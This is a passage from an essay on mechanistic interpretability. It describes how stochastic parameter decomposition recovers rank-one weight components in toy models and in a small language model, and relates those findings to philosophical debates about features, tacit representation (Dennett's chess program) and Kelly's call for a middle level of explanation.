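*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is an arrow for one input. With five inputs and two neurons, training often arranges the arrows as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose each arrow has length one, each entry of *b* is −0.31, and only the first input is on, with a value of 1. Then *W*ᵀ*Wx* gives the cosines of the angles between the first arrow and all five, which are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After we add *b*, only the first number is positive, so the output is (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). This correctly identifies which input was on, and longer arrows would bring the first output closer to 1.

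If we delete the other four columns, the comparisons become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Adding *b* gives 0.69 and four negative numbers, so the output is again (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The network therefore needs only the first column on this input. The obvious components are the five columns, each placed in its own matrix with zeros everywhere else. They add up to *W*, each has rank one, and the network doesn't need an input's column when that input is off. Splitting *W* by neuron would give only two components, and most inputs would need both. Standard ways of factoring a matrix can't find more than two here either.

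The method found the five columns. Its components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the real columns, with an average cosine of 0.998, but were only about 89 percent as long. With 40 inputs and 10 neurons, the average cosine was 0.996 and the length about 94 percent. Braun and colleagues also trained a network to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. When they deleted half the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output hardly changed.

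Some components also partly handled a second input, and this happened more often in a network with two layers. The five-input case worked only after a special adjustment. Worse, each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to choose *k*, the number of components used at once, which they wouldn't normally know for a real model.

### From toy models to a small language model

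Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose *k*. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and trained small additional networks to predict how important each piece is on each input. This causal importance, *g*, runs from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

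where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If *g* is 0, anything from none of it to all of it may remain, and the output should be the same regardless. One loss penalises changes to the output and another penalises high values of *g*, so a subcomponent should get a high value only when the network can't do without it. The method recovered the expected parts of every toy model they tried, including two that had been very hard for the earlier method.

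Random deletions can still miss subcomponents whose effects cancel out. If one subcomponent adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, although each affects the score. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging way to delete supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They also penalised subcomponents for being important too often, because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated functions.

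They applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the Llama model with the coffee entries. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents in all and about 205 on any one token. In further runs, they allowed the method between half and four times as many subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict a layer's output from its input, instead used nearly every entry they had. A superfluous subcomponent is easy to detect with this method, because the method will sometimes switch it on when the network doesn't need it, which changes the output. So the size that researchers choose affects this decomposition much less than it affects an autoencoder's.

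The decomposed model matches the original only moderately well. With every subcomponent in place, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. With random deletions, that figure fell to 27 percent. The decomposition held up fairly well when the adversary had 20 steps to search for damaging deletions, but Bushnaq and colleagues write that it is "clearly not at all robust" to 160. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but the longer attack shows that subcomponents the method counts as unimportant can matter a great deal in combination.

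### Describing the components

None of these losses includes a term for what a component represents, so eliminativists can fairly claim that researchers have found parts of a network without using content. But Bushnaq and colleagues then describe most of the subcomponents by the text that activates them or the words they promote.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to produce this prediction. Four of them carry what the researchers call a "femaleness attribute" from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. Deleting one of these four from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The same six subcomponents also produced "her" after "The lady lost". Someone who knew only the label "female" could have predicted this without the calculation that the weights alone would require.

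However, the six subcomponents are only part of the mechanism. When the adversary could partly restore the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Keeping the probability at 0.443 against the adversary took 150 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain them all. Their short representational summary covers only a small part of the computation.

An eliminativist might say that "female" is shorthand for a list of tokens. Such a list can describe some subcomponents, such as one that responds to the word "it", but not one that responds to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", the verb subcomponent is important on the first "like" but not the second, even though the token is the same. Stich could still accept the label "verb", because being a verb is a grammatical property, and grammar is a matter of form.

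He would have more trouble with a pair of subcomponents that direct attention from a verb such as "is" or "seems" back to an earlier "it". Bushnaq and colleagues call the pair an "overzealous" detector because it often connects a verb with an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence. A purely causal description of the pair gives no grounds for this criticism, which assumes that the pair is supposed to pick out phrases like "it is" and sometimes gets this wrong. Hutto and Myin say that no correlation can supply that kind of standard.

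Braun and colleagues keep features but suggest defining them as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. This reduction correctly excludes "cat or car" as a feature when a network has one component for cats and another for cars, even though we could easily train a probe to detect it. But the definition doesn't account for mistakes. If a car at dusk activates the cat component, the feature becomes "cat, or car at dusk", so the disjunction problem that arises when features are defined by activations also arises when they are defined by weights.

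*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reintroduces features more openly. It represents each component as a matrix *uv*ᵀ, which contributes *g*(*v* · *x*)*u* to the output, and interprets *v* as determining what information the component reads from the activations and *u* as determining what it writes for later layers. The formula contains only multiplication, but researchers have to look at the inputs again to say which information a component reads.

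They also need such descriptions to use the components in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted their model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They found several subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon, chose one, and replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o". The edit was simple arithmetic, but they had to know what the subcomponent responds to in order to know where to make it. The edit worked, although fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

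### Dennett's chess program

A true description of a network might also match none of its components. Daniel Dennett gave an example in the 1970s, taken from a chess programmer who criticized a rival program for wanting to get its queen out early. The criticism is useful because it lets an opponent plan to chase the queen around the board. But even a careful search of the program wouldn't find a state with the content *I should get my queen out early*. Dennett later used the term "tacit representation" for cases in which a system is built to behave in a certain way without a state that represents the rule.

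Suppose the program prefers positions where its pieces can reach many squares. A queen can usually reach more squares than any other piece, so the program tends to bring it out. We can explain each move by this preference and the program's search through possible continuations. Yet the programmer's remark goes beyond past games, because it implies that if we block the queen's usual route, the program will probably find another. A program that copied its first few moves from a book would not, so the remark would be false of it even if both programs had played the same openings so far.

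A phrase that describes a tendency can't explain that tendency. It would be empty to say that the program brings its queen out early because it wants to. To explain the tendency, we need the scoring rule. But the phrase can explain other things, such as why the program keeps losing to opponents who attack the queen.

Some representation has to be tacit. A program might store the rule for how knights move, but then something has to apply the rule. If applying it always required another stored rule, the program would never move a knight. At some point, it must work in a way that fits the rule without consulting another one. The reasons for a decision can be tacit too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose a move because a long search found better positions after it than after the alternatives, without any single state representing why the move is good.

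Parameter decomposition allows for tacit representation, which the strong feature hypothesis rules out by requiring a direction for everything the model computes with. Bushnaq and colleagues may have found a case. They repeated their analysis with "The prince lost", and again found six subcomponents that were enough to predict the right word, "his". But the ones that carried information from "prince" were also active in text about women, and when the researchers ran "The princess lost" through these six alone, the model still predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts male pronouns unless something counts against them. If so, it is fair to say that the model assumes people are male, but no subcomponent represents that assumption. It consists in the combination of one pathway that operates for both men and women and another that overrides it for women.

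Eliminativists are right that a phrase like "assumes male" names no part of the model, but this is no reason to stop using it. Reductionists can keep it too, by saying which facts about the pathways make it true, without finding a separate representation of the assumption. Researchers who looked only for a direction labelled "assumes male" might find none and wrongly conclude that the model had no such bias. They could make the same mistake about goals or deception.

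### Kelly's middle level

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that descriptions of circuits and descriptions borrowed from psychology both miss the level at which we should explain language models. In terms of Marr's three levels, he thinks we know a model's task and its hardware but little about the algorithm in between. Researchers who study circuits explain particular behaviours, but Kelly says a complete catalogue of circuits would not be a theory of the model, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine. Researchers who describe models as reasoning or planning start from what models can do, and then have trouble explaining why an ability disappears when the task is reworded.

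Kelly's complaint about parts lists fits the princess example, where one pronoun required 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that explanations that withstand the adversary can be combined into more general ones, but so far they have traced only a few predictions. Kelly wants a theory that explains how such local mechanisms combine, why training produces such rich internal organisation, how that organisation leads to outputs, and why some abilities appear suddenly.

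Kelly proposes that language models are "large-scale representational compression systems", meaning that they compress the distinctions and relationships that language expresses, as well as the statistics of the text. He supports this with the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a system can cope with varied surroundings only if its own internal states are varied enough. He infers that a model that predicts human language well must have representations about as varied as the things people write about.

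Ashby's law only weakly supports this. It requires a system to have many internal states, but they need not represent anything. When the modular-addition network had only memorised its training examples, it already had enough different states to answer them. To show that a model's states are representations, Kelly needs other evidence, such as directions for truth that carry over to new topics and change the output when researchers alter them. Stich would describe those directions by their form and their effects, and Egan would treat "truth" as a gloss.

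Kelly's requirement that a theory explain how local mechanisms combine doesn't depend on that dispute. Researchers could begin to meet it by working out how the other 144 subcomponents affect the prediction of "her", whether or not they say that any of these subcomponents represents a princess.
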